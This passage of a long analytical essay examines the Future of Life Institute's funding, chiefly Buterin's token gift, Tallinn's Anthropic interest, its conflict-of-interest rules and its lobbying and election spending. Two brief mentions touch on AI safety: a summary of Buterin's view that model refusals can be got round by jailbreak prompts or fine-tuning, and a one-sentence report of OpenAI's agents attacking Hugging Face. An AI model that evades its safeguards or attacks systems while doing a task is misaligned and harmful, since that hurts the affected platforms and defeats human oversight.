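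A stronger argument is that Buterin's ideas about AI favour the technology he works on. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) set out a philosophy he calls d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things. He wants people to develop protective technologies faster, such as vaccines and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. He counts blockchains and cryptography among these technologies and writes that the same worldview motivates his work on them. If governments adopted d/acc, they would probably spend more on the kind of technology Buterin builds.

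FLI's programme that autumn was quite different, with licences and central federal authority. Almost any other programme would have better suited a donor who hoped to enrich Ethereum through AI policy.

Buterin shared FLI's fear. In the essay he described AI as a new kind of mind that might overtake ours, and he argued that a superintelligent system with almost any goal would seek resources and safety, both of which could bring it into conflict with people. He called this argument speculative, but thought it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny. He also reported polling people on three platforms about whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. Large majorities chose delay, whichever monopolist he named. The result surprised him, because he thought even a ten-year delay would be extremely harmful.

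Buterin wrote the essay two and a half years after the gift, so it is only indirect evidence of what he wanted in May 2021. The way he gave the money away is better evidence. He was trying to get rid of the tokens before the bubble burst. According to Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, published on the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, he sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends charities. He gave half of what he still held to CryptoRelief and half to FLI. This looks much more like an attempt to dispose of the tokens quickly than an attempt to buy a policy.

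The cash FLI received came from people who bought SHIB, and some of them must have lost money. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* warns traders about "philanthropy dumps", in which a charity sells a donated memecoin and drives down its price. A charity that warns the public about reckless technology might feel some discomfort at living off a speculative craze. But the buyers chose to gamble on a joke currency and got the tokens they paid for, which is very different from what happened to Bankman-Fried's customers, who had deposited money with his exchange and could not get it back.

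### The break of March 2026

The question of control is easier to answer, because Buterin and FLI have disagreed in public. On 13 March 2026, he published a long post on X complaining that people kept mentioning his gift and connecting him to "various policy actions" by FLI. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reproduces his words.

Buterin wrote that FLI showed him a roadmap in 2021 that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as work for peace and on what he called "pro-epistemics", meaning helping people find the truth when others want to mislead them. FLI later made what he called "an internal pivot" to cultural and political action. By his account, as summarised in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, the reason FLI gave him was that AGI was approaching quickly and somebody had to counter the lobbying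 budgets of the large AI companies. FLI did not immediately reply to Malwa's request for comment.

The word "pivot" is only partly right. FLI had made *Slaughterbots* and hired lobbyists in Washington before Buterin gave it anything, so he was funding a group that already campaigned. It still pays for work on nuclear war and biodiversity, and grants made up 58 per cent of its spending in 2025. But some of those grants go to groups that also campaign, and FLI spent six times as much on marketing in 2025 as in 2023. A donor who had read a roadmap about research and peace in 2021 could fairly feel that FLI had become a different organisation.

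Buterin's main example was biological weapons. FLI's chief method, he wrote, was to build safeguards into AI models and DNA synthesis machines so that both refuse dangerous requests. He called this "very fragile". A user can jailbreak a model with a prompt that gets round its refusals. A user can also fine-tune it, or train it further, until it stops refusing, which is especially easy with an open model. A government that relies on refusals will therefore want to ban open models. Buterin feared that it would then back "one good-guy AI company" and stop everyone else from catching up.

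The first half of this argument fits the limits on open models that FLI proposed in 2023. The second half fits poorly, because by 2025 FLI was asking for a ban on superintelligence that would apply to every company, including responsible ones.

Buterin also raised a problem with bans. Governments that restrict a dangerous technology tend to exempt their own security agencies, which he thought were often a source of the danger. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. FLI has at least campaigned against some government uses of AI. In its *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark praised Anthropic and OpenAI for opposing autonomous killing and mass domestic surveillance, and asked legislators to write those limits into law.

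Buterin's broadest worry was that political action with "big money pools" could provoke a backlash and produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended it. But in the same post he said he was "heartened" by *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which includes a ban on superintelligence, and he welcomed FLI's research on how to prevent AI from concentrating power. He seems to object more to safety measures that leave a few companies or agencies in charge than to regulation itself.

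Buterin has put his own money elsewhere. CryptoPotato reports that he recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and other systems for privacy and cybersecurity, less than a tenth of what FLI raised from his tokens. His views had not softened by December, when EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) described his case against "Plan C", in which laboratories that care about safety would build a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. Buterin thought this would create mistrust even among those laboratories, and he argued for wider access to open models.

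### If the donor has no control, who does?

Buterin's break with FLI is the best evidence for its claim that he has no role in its decisions. He had raised his concerns with FLI on "several occasions" before he went public. Few people can get a hearing like that, so the gift gave him some access, but not the result he wanted. His complaints in 2026 closely match what he wrote in 2023, when he had no quarrel with FLI, which makes it less likely that he staged the break to escape the bad publicity around FLI.

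Buterin had no control over how FLI used the money because he gave it without binding conditions. If a donor gives a hospital $1 million on written terms that it must build a children's ward, a court can enforce those terms, but if the donor only sees plans for the ward and gives without conditions, the hospital can buy scanners instead. FLI's roadmap was also only a plan, and FLI was legally entitled to change it as long as it kept to its charitable purposes.

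It is harder to say whether FLI owed Buterin more than the law requires. A charity that raises money with one programme and spends it on another has at least some duty to explain itself, and the duty grows with the sum. But Buterin expected FLI to raise no more than $25 million, so nobody had agreed on what it should do with twenty times as much. AI also changed more between 2021 and 2026 than either side could have foreseen. If FLI had stuck to the roadmap to please him, critics could have complained that a cryptocurrency billionaire was dictating its work. FLI can't satisfy both the people who worry about a donor's influence and those who want it to follow the donor's wishes.

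Most charities that ignore their donors eventually run short of money. FLI's directors don't face that pressure because their main funder is Lightcone, whose board in 2022 consisted entirely of FLI directors. State officials and the IRS can step in if the directors break the law, but not just because a campaign is unwise.

Buterin has criticised a similar arrangement at OpenAI. He attacked the way its directors tried to dismiss Sam Altman, objecting to "an undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people" (Fortune, 2023). FLI's board also has five people. OpenAI's directors had far more power over AI itself, but its employees forced them to back down by threatening to leave for another job. In a similar revolt, FLI's directors would lose some staff but keep the money. Buterin's unconditional gift gave five people, whom nobody outside FLI elects, the kind of freedom he later warned against.

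### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn is a harder case than Buterin because he has both a vote and a possible financial interest. Bordelon reported that Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. The DeepMind investment probably matters little, since Google bought it in January 2014, two months before FLI began. The Anthropic investment matters a great deal because Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, the same month Buterin gave FLI his tokens.

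Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. If Tallinn had kept just 0.1% of the company, his shares would be worth $1.5 billion, more than twice the booked value of Buterin's gift. He may have sold or given away his stake since 2021. Still, an early investor in Anthropic could have more money at stake in AI law than Buterin ever did.

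The effect of such an interest would depend on the law. Licences and limits on open models could help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, so FLI's programme in 2023 may have favoured Tallinn's investment. A ban on superintelligence would hurt Anthropic badly. Its share prospectus described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. FLI wants to stop companies well before that cycle reaches its end. Any FLI director who owned Anthropic shares has therefore been supporting, since 2025, a policy that could destroy much of their value.

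Tallinn has also influenced FLI more than Buterin has. Buterin gave much more money, but he had no vote at FLI and did not get the organization he wanted. FLI writes that "no other donor" affects its positions, which amounts to admitting that Tallinn does. In the podcast interview where he talked about hiring lobbyists, Tallinn said he had spent a decade paying for research that he called "AI companies' homework", and that it was becoming clear the research would not be ready in time. Buterin reports that FLI gave a very similar reason for its pivot. Tallinn's remarks cannot have started the change, because FLI had published its pause letter eight months before the interview, but he had a vote on the board throughout and agreed with FLI's direction.

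Tallinn could answer that he became a donor, a director and an investor all because he thinks AI is dangerous and wants a say in how people build it. That may well be true, and he is open about his views, but the usual remedy for a conflict of interest is a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

### Do FLI's rules cover this?

FLI has such a rule in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), which is dated 24 February, after FLI had begun to campaign for licences and about a month before Bordelon's article. The policy applies to directors, officers, committee members and staff, so it would cover Tallinn but not Buterin. It defines a potential conflict as a financial or other interest that might influence someone's judgement or appears to, and an actual conflict as an interest so substantial that nobody could reasonably expect the person to judge independently.

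A director who has a potential conflict of interest must tell the board and leave the room while the other directors vote on whether the conflict is real. If they decide it is, the director leaves again while they vote on the matter itself. They must ask whether the transaction is fair and serves FLI's interests, and whether FLI could reasonably get a better one.

This works well for a contract. If Tallinn owned a software company and FLI wanted to buy its product, the other directors could compare prices and choose a cheaper supplier. It works much less well when the board considers whether FLI should campaign for licences, because a political position can't be judged by whether it is the most advantageous transaction available. One clause applies to every decision and forbids anyone to use a post at FLI for "any outside interests or personal agenda", but the policy gives no procedure for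 enforcing it outside transactions. FLI's staff develop its positions, and the board then checks that they fit the mission. Tallinn could take part in that check without breaking any detailed rule.

The policy treats some interests as too remote to matter, such as a director's money in a mutual fund that owns a few shares in a company. A large direct holding in Anthropic would clearly not be too remote. The policy requires the board to record any conflict a director declares in its minutes, but not to publish the minutes, so an outsider cannot tell whether Tallinn has ever left the room because of one.

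He isn't the only director with a link to an AI company. FLI refuses Google's money, yet Krakovna, one of the five people who oversee its positions, works at Google's DeepMind. She has spent years studying how AI systems go wrong, and FLI gains from having a director who knows how a leading laboratory works. But the policy lists decisions about a director's employer among the most common sources of conflict, though only if they involve a transaction. A law governing what DeepMind may build could matter far more to the company than any contract with a small charity.

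Overlapping boards also raise a practical problem. The policy does not treat a director's post at a partner organisation as a conflict in itself. If it had done so in 2022, and FLI's board had voted on a grant to Lightcone that year, four of the five directors would have had to leave the room and Krakovna would have decided alone.

FLI could easily close most of these gaps by publishing its directors' holdings in AI companies, as many parliaments do for their members, and recording who took part when the board considered each major policy.

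### Elon Musk

Musk gave FLI far less than Buterin did but had a clearer financial motive to support its pause letter. He signed it in March 2023, the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada. xAI had no model, so a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while xAI caught up. Musk had been warning about AI for almost a decade, and the letter did not lead to a pause, but the proposal is an example of a policy that a donor could support for honest reasons and still profit from.

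There is little sign that Musk steered FLI. He was on its board of advisers in March 2022, but that gave him no vote on its affairs. FLI's first round of research grants went out in 2015, so his money could not have paid for much of what FLI did in 2023. FLI's later demands also went against his interests. By 2025 he was running one of the companies that a ban on superintelligence would stop, and Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed* names him, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who did not sign that year's statement against superintelligence.

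### Does FLI act like a friend of the laboratories?

Cumming told Bordelon that FLI was not promoting rules to benefit companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. FLI's refusal of money from AI companies partly supports him, because it removes the most obvious way for a laboratory to buy FLI's help. But refusing is easy for a charity that can draw on Lightcone. A group with no reserve might need a laboratory's money to pay its rent. Buterin's gift therefore made it easier for FLI to stay independent of the industry.

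FLI's chair, Tegmark, has publicly opposed Anthropic, which a friend of the company would be unlikely to do. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the "MisAnthropic Statement", which calls on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counts at least 80 signatories, including Tegmark, but does not report that FLI signed as an organisation. Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about self-improving AI in public while racing to build it, and urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

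Tegmark was trying to talk investors out of backing Anthropic, which his fellow director Tallinn had helped to finance. If Tallinn still had shares, a successful campaign would have cost him money. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that FLI exists to protect Anthropic, or that Tallinn's investment determines what FLI's chair may say. Tegmark had praised Anthropic nine months earlier, which suggests that he judges the company by what it does. His statement also makes him an unlikely backer of the single "good-guy" company that Buterin fears.

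The statement is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because damage to Anthropic could help its competitors. Mint lists Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, among the signatories, and some of the others want AI to advance faster. The signatories accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and the Center for AI Safety alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York. If Anthropic did fight those bills, it evidently did not expect every safety law to protect it from competition. But none of this rebuts Mitchell's argument about licences, which could entrench the largest companies even if FLI's directors disliked all of them.

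Anthropic's flotation will also test FLI's funding rule. The rule bars donations from Big Tech and from companies trying to build AGI, but it does not mention their shareholders or employees. If an early investor sold Anthropic shares and gave FLI the proceeds, FLI could accept the money without breaking its published rule.

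## How large is the money beside what its opponents spend?

Ben Cumming, FLI's spokesman, told Bordelon in 2024 that FLI's efforts "pale in comparison" with those of Big Tech. Whether he was right depends partly on whether one compares how much money each side holds or how much it spends over a given period. FLI raised about $500 million from Buterin's tokens, but it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants.

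Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported about $19 million of federal lobbying in 2023, more than 100 times Bordelon's figure of $180,000 for FLI's lobbying that year. The booked value of Buterin's gift is about 34 times Meta's total, but that ratio compares the full value of a gift with a single year's lobbying.

Comparing reserves also favours Cumming. Meta held more than $60 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2023. A year earlier, FLI and its two sister foundations held $184.3 million, or about twice that if the untraced grants stayed within the group. But Meta needs most of its money for data centres and staff, whereas FLI's fund exists only to serve FLI's mission. A critic can fairly reply that a dollar in the fund is much more likely to be spent on a campaign than a dollar at Meta.

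### Lobbyists and think tanks

Meta's federal lobbying spending rose to about $26 million in 2025. That is about 70 times the $360,000 a year that FLI was paying Dentons by then, on the highest reading of the filings. The ratio overstates Meta's lead in AI lobbying, because the company also lobbies on privacy, tax and children's safety, while Dentons registered to lobby only on AI policy for FLI.

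OpenAI is a closer match in subject, and it reported only $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023. FLI spent about 70 per cent as much that year as the company, whose model its pause letter had named. Cumming's claim was therefore true of Big Tech but not of OpenAI. In 2024, however, OpenAI reported $1.76 million, which is more than the $1 million FLI can legally spend on lobbying in any year.

The cryptocurrency industry, where FLI's fund began, also spends far more on lobbying than FLI does. According to Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*, Coinbase and Ripple together spent $18 million lobbying Congress between January 2025 and August 2026. That is almost $11 million a year, or about 30 times FLI's highest estimated rate. Even so, the Clarity Act, which the industry was pushing, failed to advance in the Senate in September 2026, by 49 votes to 50.

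The gap is narrower in Brussels, probably in part because the EU defines lobbying more broadly. Meta declared about €10 million of EU lobbying for 2024, about 22 times FLI's €446,619. Corporate Europe Observatory put the whole technology industry's lobbying at €151 million a year in 2025. FLI's costs were about 0.3 per cent of that, although Google and Meta also lobbied in Brussels on many issues besides the AI Act.

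Think tanks and civil-liberties groups are more like FLI, and Bordelon compared FLI's assets with those of the Brookings Institution and the ACLU Foundation. Each of them holds several hundred million dollars, as FLI did at the end of 2021. But both spend much more each year than FLI did when he wrote. Brookings spends roughly $100 million a year and the ACLU Foundation spends more than that, while FLI spent $16.3 million in 2023, including some money that went to Lightcone and came back.

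FLI has since closed part of the gap, spending nearly half as much in 2025 as Brookings does in a typical year. But FLI gave most of that money to others, while Brookings spends most of its money on its own scholars. Excluding the grants it made, FLI spent $19.5 million, about a fifth of the Brookings budget. FLI is therefore a medium-sized advocacy group with an unusually large reserve, which would let it continue for longer than most groups of its size without raising money.

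### The industry's election fund

In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections). It aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter AI rules. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that the network started with $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One affiliate works in Democratic races, another in Republican ones, and a non-profit, Build American AI, can run adverts on political issues without naming its donors.

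By April 2026 the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Federal filings support a smaller figure. In June, WYSU (2026), an Ohio radio station, cited an OpenSecrets tally of just over $75 million. The main committee reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), and it raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, which together make $75.3 million. The remaining $65 million or so of the claimed total may be pledges, or money that donors gave to the affiliates and the non-profit.

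FLI's reserve was larger than Leading the Future's. Lightcone appeared to hold $174.4 million on its latest return, while Leading the Future says it entered 2026 with $70 million in cash. Cumming's claim is therefore wrong about this opponent if the measure is money held. But Leading the Future can spend all its money on electing or defeating candidates, and a charity can't spend any on that.

The network's money also proved less secure than its launch suggested. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the network received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 and that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. Buterin also changed his mind about FLI, but FLI already had his donation by then.

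The industry had other political groups besides Leading the Future. Meta announced a separate California committee with tens of millions of dollars for state races. In September 2026 Moore reported that a group backed by Marc Andreessen and Brockman claimed to have $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres. Some of that money may overlap with the $140 million, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

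### What the safety side spent

Donors who wanted stricter rules were slow to match the industry. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) still described groups focused on AI safety as "far behind industry fundraising". By the November election, those groups had probably outspent Leading the Future.

They worked mainly through Public First, a network of a non-profit and several super PACs. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the non-profit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's count of federal filings up to 20 October, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives Bloomberg's totals from after the vote.

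| Measure | Leading the Future | Groups for stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | Over $140 million, by its own account (Axios) | $80 million, Public First Action only (Scripps News) |
| Spending on federal races to 20 October (UA.News) | About $34 million | $39 million |
| Spending on the midterms as a whole (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, Public First only, by its own account |

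The totals in the last row are higher partly because they cover the final two weeks of the campaign. They probably also include spending that does not appear in federal filings as support for or opposition to a candidate. In every row, the two sides' spending was of the same order of magnitude, while registered lobbying was far less balanced.

The safety side also had donors beyond the groups in the table. International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026) cites an analysis that put total spending by safety groups and individual donors at about $48 million by mid-October, including contributions from AI researchers and technology workers. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and non-profit.

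Spending on a single congressional race was large compared with FLI's own. Alex Bores, a state legislator behind New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress in Manhattan in June. Fortune (2026) reported that safety groups spent $19 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. The $8 million was more than FLI spent on marketing worldwide in 2025, and the $19 million was about as much as it spent that year on everything except grants. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Neither network had spent heavily to support Lasher, who promised on election night to take no cues from either.

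Others spent more than the two AI networks. NDTV Profit reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million and that Elon Musk, FLI's first large donor, spent more than $445 million. Musk therefore spent nearly as much on one election as FLI raised from Buterin's tokens.

Not all the safety money belongs on FLI's side of the argument. Anthropic, whose donations FLI refuses, supplied about $40 million of Public First Action's $80 million. Anthropic supports stricter rules than OpenAI does, but it also builds the kind of system that FLI wants to prohibit. Public First and FLI may agree on a bill about safety tests but disagree completely about whether superintelligence should exist.

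### Did FLI pay for any of it?

None of these accounts of the election lists FLI as a donor to either side. Giving to a super PAC would put FLI's tax exemption at risk, and FLI would have little reason to do so when Anthropic and wealthy individuals could legally donate.

The records do not rule out indirect help, however. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that Public First's network had received $20 million from Anthropic by June and "millions more from donors whose identities are not public". Public First Action, like Leading the Future's non-profit, does not have to name its donors, and it can pass their money on. According to Axios, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to its affiliated super PAC in one quarter, and the super PAC's filing would list only the non-profit as the source.

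FLI could legally give a group like Public First Action a grant restricted to charitable work, which might free up the group's other money for elections. Nothing suggests that FLI did so. If it made such a grant in 2026, outsiders will eventually be able to check, because its tax return for that year should name the recipient. FLI's directors could also give their own money, which would not count against FLI's limits.

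### The billion-dollar totals

Some critics add FLI's money to that of other groups and present the total as the budget of a single movement. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traced his claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk. Weiss-Blatt lists Buterin, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, among the main donors.

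Buterin's gift accounts for much of the $1 billion. In a post on X, which survives in a collection of bookmarks called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt said that two earlier summaries of the funding, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out FLI's $665 million. She added it to each, which gave totals of about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The gift makes up 57 per cent of the lower total and 43 per cent of the higher one.

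Including the gift is reasonable when measuring what donors have given, but not when measuring what anyone has spent on persuading the public. FLI sold the tokens for at least $120 million less than their booked value. From 2021 to 2025, its traceable spending outside its own group came to about $100 million, or about $280 million if the untraced $180.9 million also left the group. Lightcone had given roughly another $30 million to others by 2024. Even the highest of these estimates is less than half of $665 million, and it includes research, conservation and salaries. Most of the difference is money that FLI lost on its investments or that the group still holds.

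Adding a gift to a list of grants can also count the same money more than once. Suppose Buterin gives FLI a dollar, FLI passes it to Lightcone, Lightcone returns it three years later, and FLI grants it to a university. A database that treats each transfer as funding records four dollars, but the university has only one. This is a problem with FLI's accounts because FLI and its two sister foundations moved about $258 million among themselves between 2022 and 2025. Weiss-Blatt's totals may contain such duplicates, depending on whether the earlier summaries already included grants that FLI had made.

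Weiss-Blatt's later map of the field, from October 2026, has a much larger total of $2.879 billion. About 71 per cent of this comes from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds. All other donors together account for about $835 million. If the map includes Buterin's gift at its booked value, the gift is 23 per cent of the total. Its share of the supposed movement's funding would then have fallen from more than half to less than a quarter only because the list had grown.

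Much of Coefficient's money pays for work that has little to do with lobbying. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports a $36 million grant in November 2025 to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyse its own agents' July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face. A company would be unlikely to do this if it saw Redwood as part of a campaign against it. Redwood's research can support a case for regulation, as can research at OpenAI.

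The largest total comes from a Bull Moose Project report, which counts $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion pledged by a network of donors around Coefficient. The New York Post publicised the report in an article that Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called deceptive. The pledged money has not been spent and may go to any cause. The $5.9 billion also seems to cover much more than AI, since Coefficient has long funded work on global health. The report counts only $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, as going to political candidates, groups with undisclosed donors and AI safety organisations, among which it names FLI.

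In the Post's article, Nathan Leamer complained that the "doomers" didn't care about the consequences of their campaign. Leamer was describing his opponents, since he runs Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future. His interest is a good reason to check what the figures include, though it doesn't make them wrong. The same caution applies to Public First's figures for its own success.

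Sacks's argument also requires the money to have made Americans more wary of AI. As evidence, he cited polls in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The polls don't show what caused the difference. The two countries also differ in their press, their labour markets and how freely people answer pollsters, and Sacks did not show that Americans who had seen more of the campaigning trusted AI less.

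Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction that the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the campaign has been poor value for its donors. HR NEWS attributes much of the 2026 backlash against data centres to electricity bills, which people would have noticed without a charity's campaign. FLI has advertised about chatbots and children as well as superintelligence, so it may have contributed to the public mood. But even if it had spent its entire 2025 marketing budget in the United States, it would have spent less than two cents per American.

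## Is a large fund objectionable whoever gave it?

Most of the claims in Bordelon's article were about the size of FLI's fund, and Buterin later warned about "big money pools" himself. Political theorists have worked out a broader case against large funds, which rests on equality. Applied to a group like FLI, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Money buys access to lawmakers and the attention of the public.
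2. People who control much more money therefore have much more political influence than everyone else.
3. Citizens of a democracy should have something close to an equal chance to influence its laws.
4. A fund that pays its own way does not have to answer to voters, members or new donors, so nobody outside can easily correct the inequality.

If all four claims are true, a large fund is a problem for democracy even when everyone who runs it is honest.

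### The theory of philanthropic power

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, defends a version of this argument in *Just Giving* (2018). He sees philanthropy as the use of private wealth for public influence, and therefore as a form of power that deserves scrutiny, according to Quartz's *Philanthropists don't deserve our gratitude, says a Stanford ethicist*. *Plutocrats or Pluralists?*, a critical review from the donor association Philanthropy Roundtable, quotes his standard as "equal opportunity for political influence". In Pocket's *Against Big Philanthropy*, Reich calls the power of large donors "unaccountable, non-transparent, donor-directed, perpetual, and tax-subsidized".

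FLI fits only part of that description. Nobody outside the group elects or dismisses its directors, so it is largely unaccountable. It publishes more than the law requires, but outsiders can't follow the money that Lightcone puts into a donor-advised fund. Buterin does not direct FLI, though Tallinn, another donor, has a vote. At the rate Lightcone has been giving money away, the fund is unlikely to last forever.

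FLI's charitable status gives it a tax subsidy. Reich also objects to the tax deduction for donors, which helps the rich more than ordinary people, as Publishers Weekly's review of *Just Giving* explains. Deducting a $100 gift saves $30 for someone taxed at 30 per cent but only $10 for someone taxed at 10 per cent. Buterin's tax returns are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether he claimed a deduction.

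In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, raises two objections to philanthropy. According to a reviewer quoted by Access Philanthropy, they are that it can be an exercise of plutocratic (wealth-based) power and that it can be paternalistic. Saunders-Hastings wants people to judge philanthropy by its wider political consequences as well as its benefits, according to University of Chicago Press (2022). On her view, FLI could have too much power even if it is right about AI and saves lives.

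Donors are paternalistic when they replace people's judgement about what is good for them with their own, as a foundation might if it took over a town's schools and ran them its own way. FLI is less open to this criticism because it can't impose a licence or a ban. It has to persuade legislators, whom voters can remove, and its 2025 statement made strong public buy-in a condition for lifting its proposed ban on superintelligence. But people who worry about plutocratic power object to the use of private money to persuade legislators, so that criticism applies more to FLI.

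Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) mocks Reich's list of adjectives by calling scholarly books like his own an "unaccountable, nontransparent, and perpetual exercise of power". The adjectives alone are not enough to justify restrictions, since few people want to restrict scholars on those grounds. The pArody is a weaker reply to objections about a fund's size. Anyone who disagrees with a book can write another at modest cost, but matching a $500 million fund takes a second fortune. How much this matters depends on whether the richer side usually gets its way.

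### Does the richer side win?

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, ran an unusually broad test of this in Washington. Much earlier research had studied famous fights, which are a poor guide to ordinary lobbying, so the team picked organisations at random from lobbying reports, with busier ones more likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had worked on most recently. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to hearing tests for infants. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", and followed each issue for about four years.

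Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 per cent of the issues they could compare, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 per cent. Across eight kinds of resources, including membership and allies in government, the figure ranged from 45 to 56 per cent, which is close to chance. They conclude that resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. On 58 of the 98 issues, policy had not changed after four years.

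"It's not that money doesn't matter," Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors. Its effect is hard to see partly because wealthy groups attract wealthy opponents, and partly because rich and poor groups often work on the same side. For example, drug companies fought AIDS campaigners over a plan to let manufacturers make cheap generic medicines for Africa. The companies' trade association was one of the richest lobbies in the study, while the campaign group ACT UP had no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff. But ACT UP had many allies, so the two sides were much closer in resources than ACT UP and the trade association were. The companies still had more money, but President Clinton adopted the plan by executive order after Congress dropped it.

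One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on seven and prevented any change on six of them. Advocates of change had it on 12 and got some change on five, or 42 per cent. Policy changed on 41 per cent of all 98 issues, so the extra money seems to have helped the advocates little. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a large fund is more useful for blocking laws than for passing them.

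Money mattered somewhat more in a statistical model that controlled for other factors. Baumgartner and colleagues compared a side at the 20th percentile of resources, relative to its opponents, with one at the 80th. For defenders of existing policy, the chance of success over two years rose from 76 to 94 per cent. For advocates of change it rose from 17 to 32 per cent, though that effect had disappeared after four years. The president mattered more than money did. If the administration defended existing policy, the chance of changing it within two years fell from 24 to 6 per cent.

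FLI is demanding licences, but the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Its money could have more effect in the dispute over state AI laws, where FLI wants to keep existing rules.

### The evidence from Brussels

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They found 112 disputed issues in these proposals and asked Commission officials to place everyone who had lobbied on each issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The officials also placed the final law on the scale, along with the outcome if no law had passed. The researchers then calculated how far each law had moved policy towards or away from what each group wanted:

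success = (distance from the group's position to the no-law outcome) − (distance from the group's position to the final law)

One of the issues was tyre noise. Manufacturers wanted no new limits, and there would have been none without a law, so their position and the no-law outcome were both at 0. Environmental groups were at 100, and the final law was at 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

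Across all the issues, citizen groups, which campaign for causes unrelated to their members' jobs, scored an average of 25, while businesses scored −2. About 65 per cent of citizen groups gained something, compared with 39 per cent of businesses. The number of staff a group employed made no significant difference, though the researchers had that figure for only about half the groups. Businesses did better on issues that drew little attention and on those where the European Parliament had only a limited role.

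The measure favours groups that want new laws, because the Commission rarely proposes one that it expects to fail, and a company that wants no law cannot score above zero. The main result held even when the researchers left out all groups in that position. But Dür and colleagues acknowledge that they measured success rather than influence, since a group also scores well if lawmakers would have done what it wanted anyway. They also did not study the period before the Commission made its proposals, when businesses may have kept some subjects off the agenda.

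FLI's experience with the AI Act fits this pattern. FLI was a citizen group that wanted more regulation, the law was controversial, and the Parliament had full powers over it. Groups in that position usually gained something, and having more staff did not noticeably help them. A competent campaign group would therefore be expected to have about as much success as FLI's partial success, with or without Buterin's gift.

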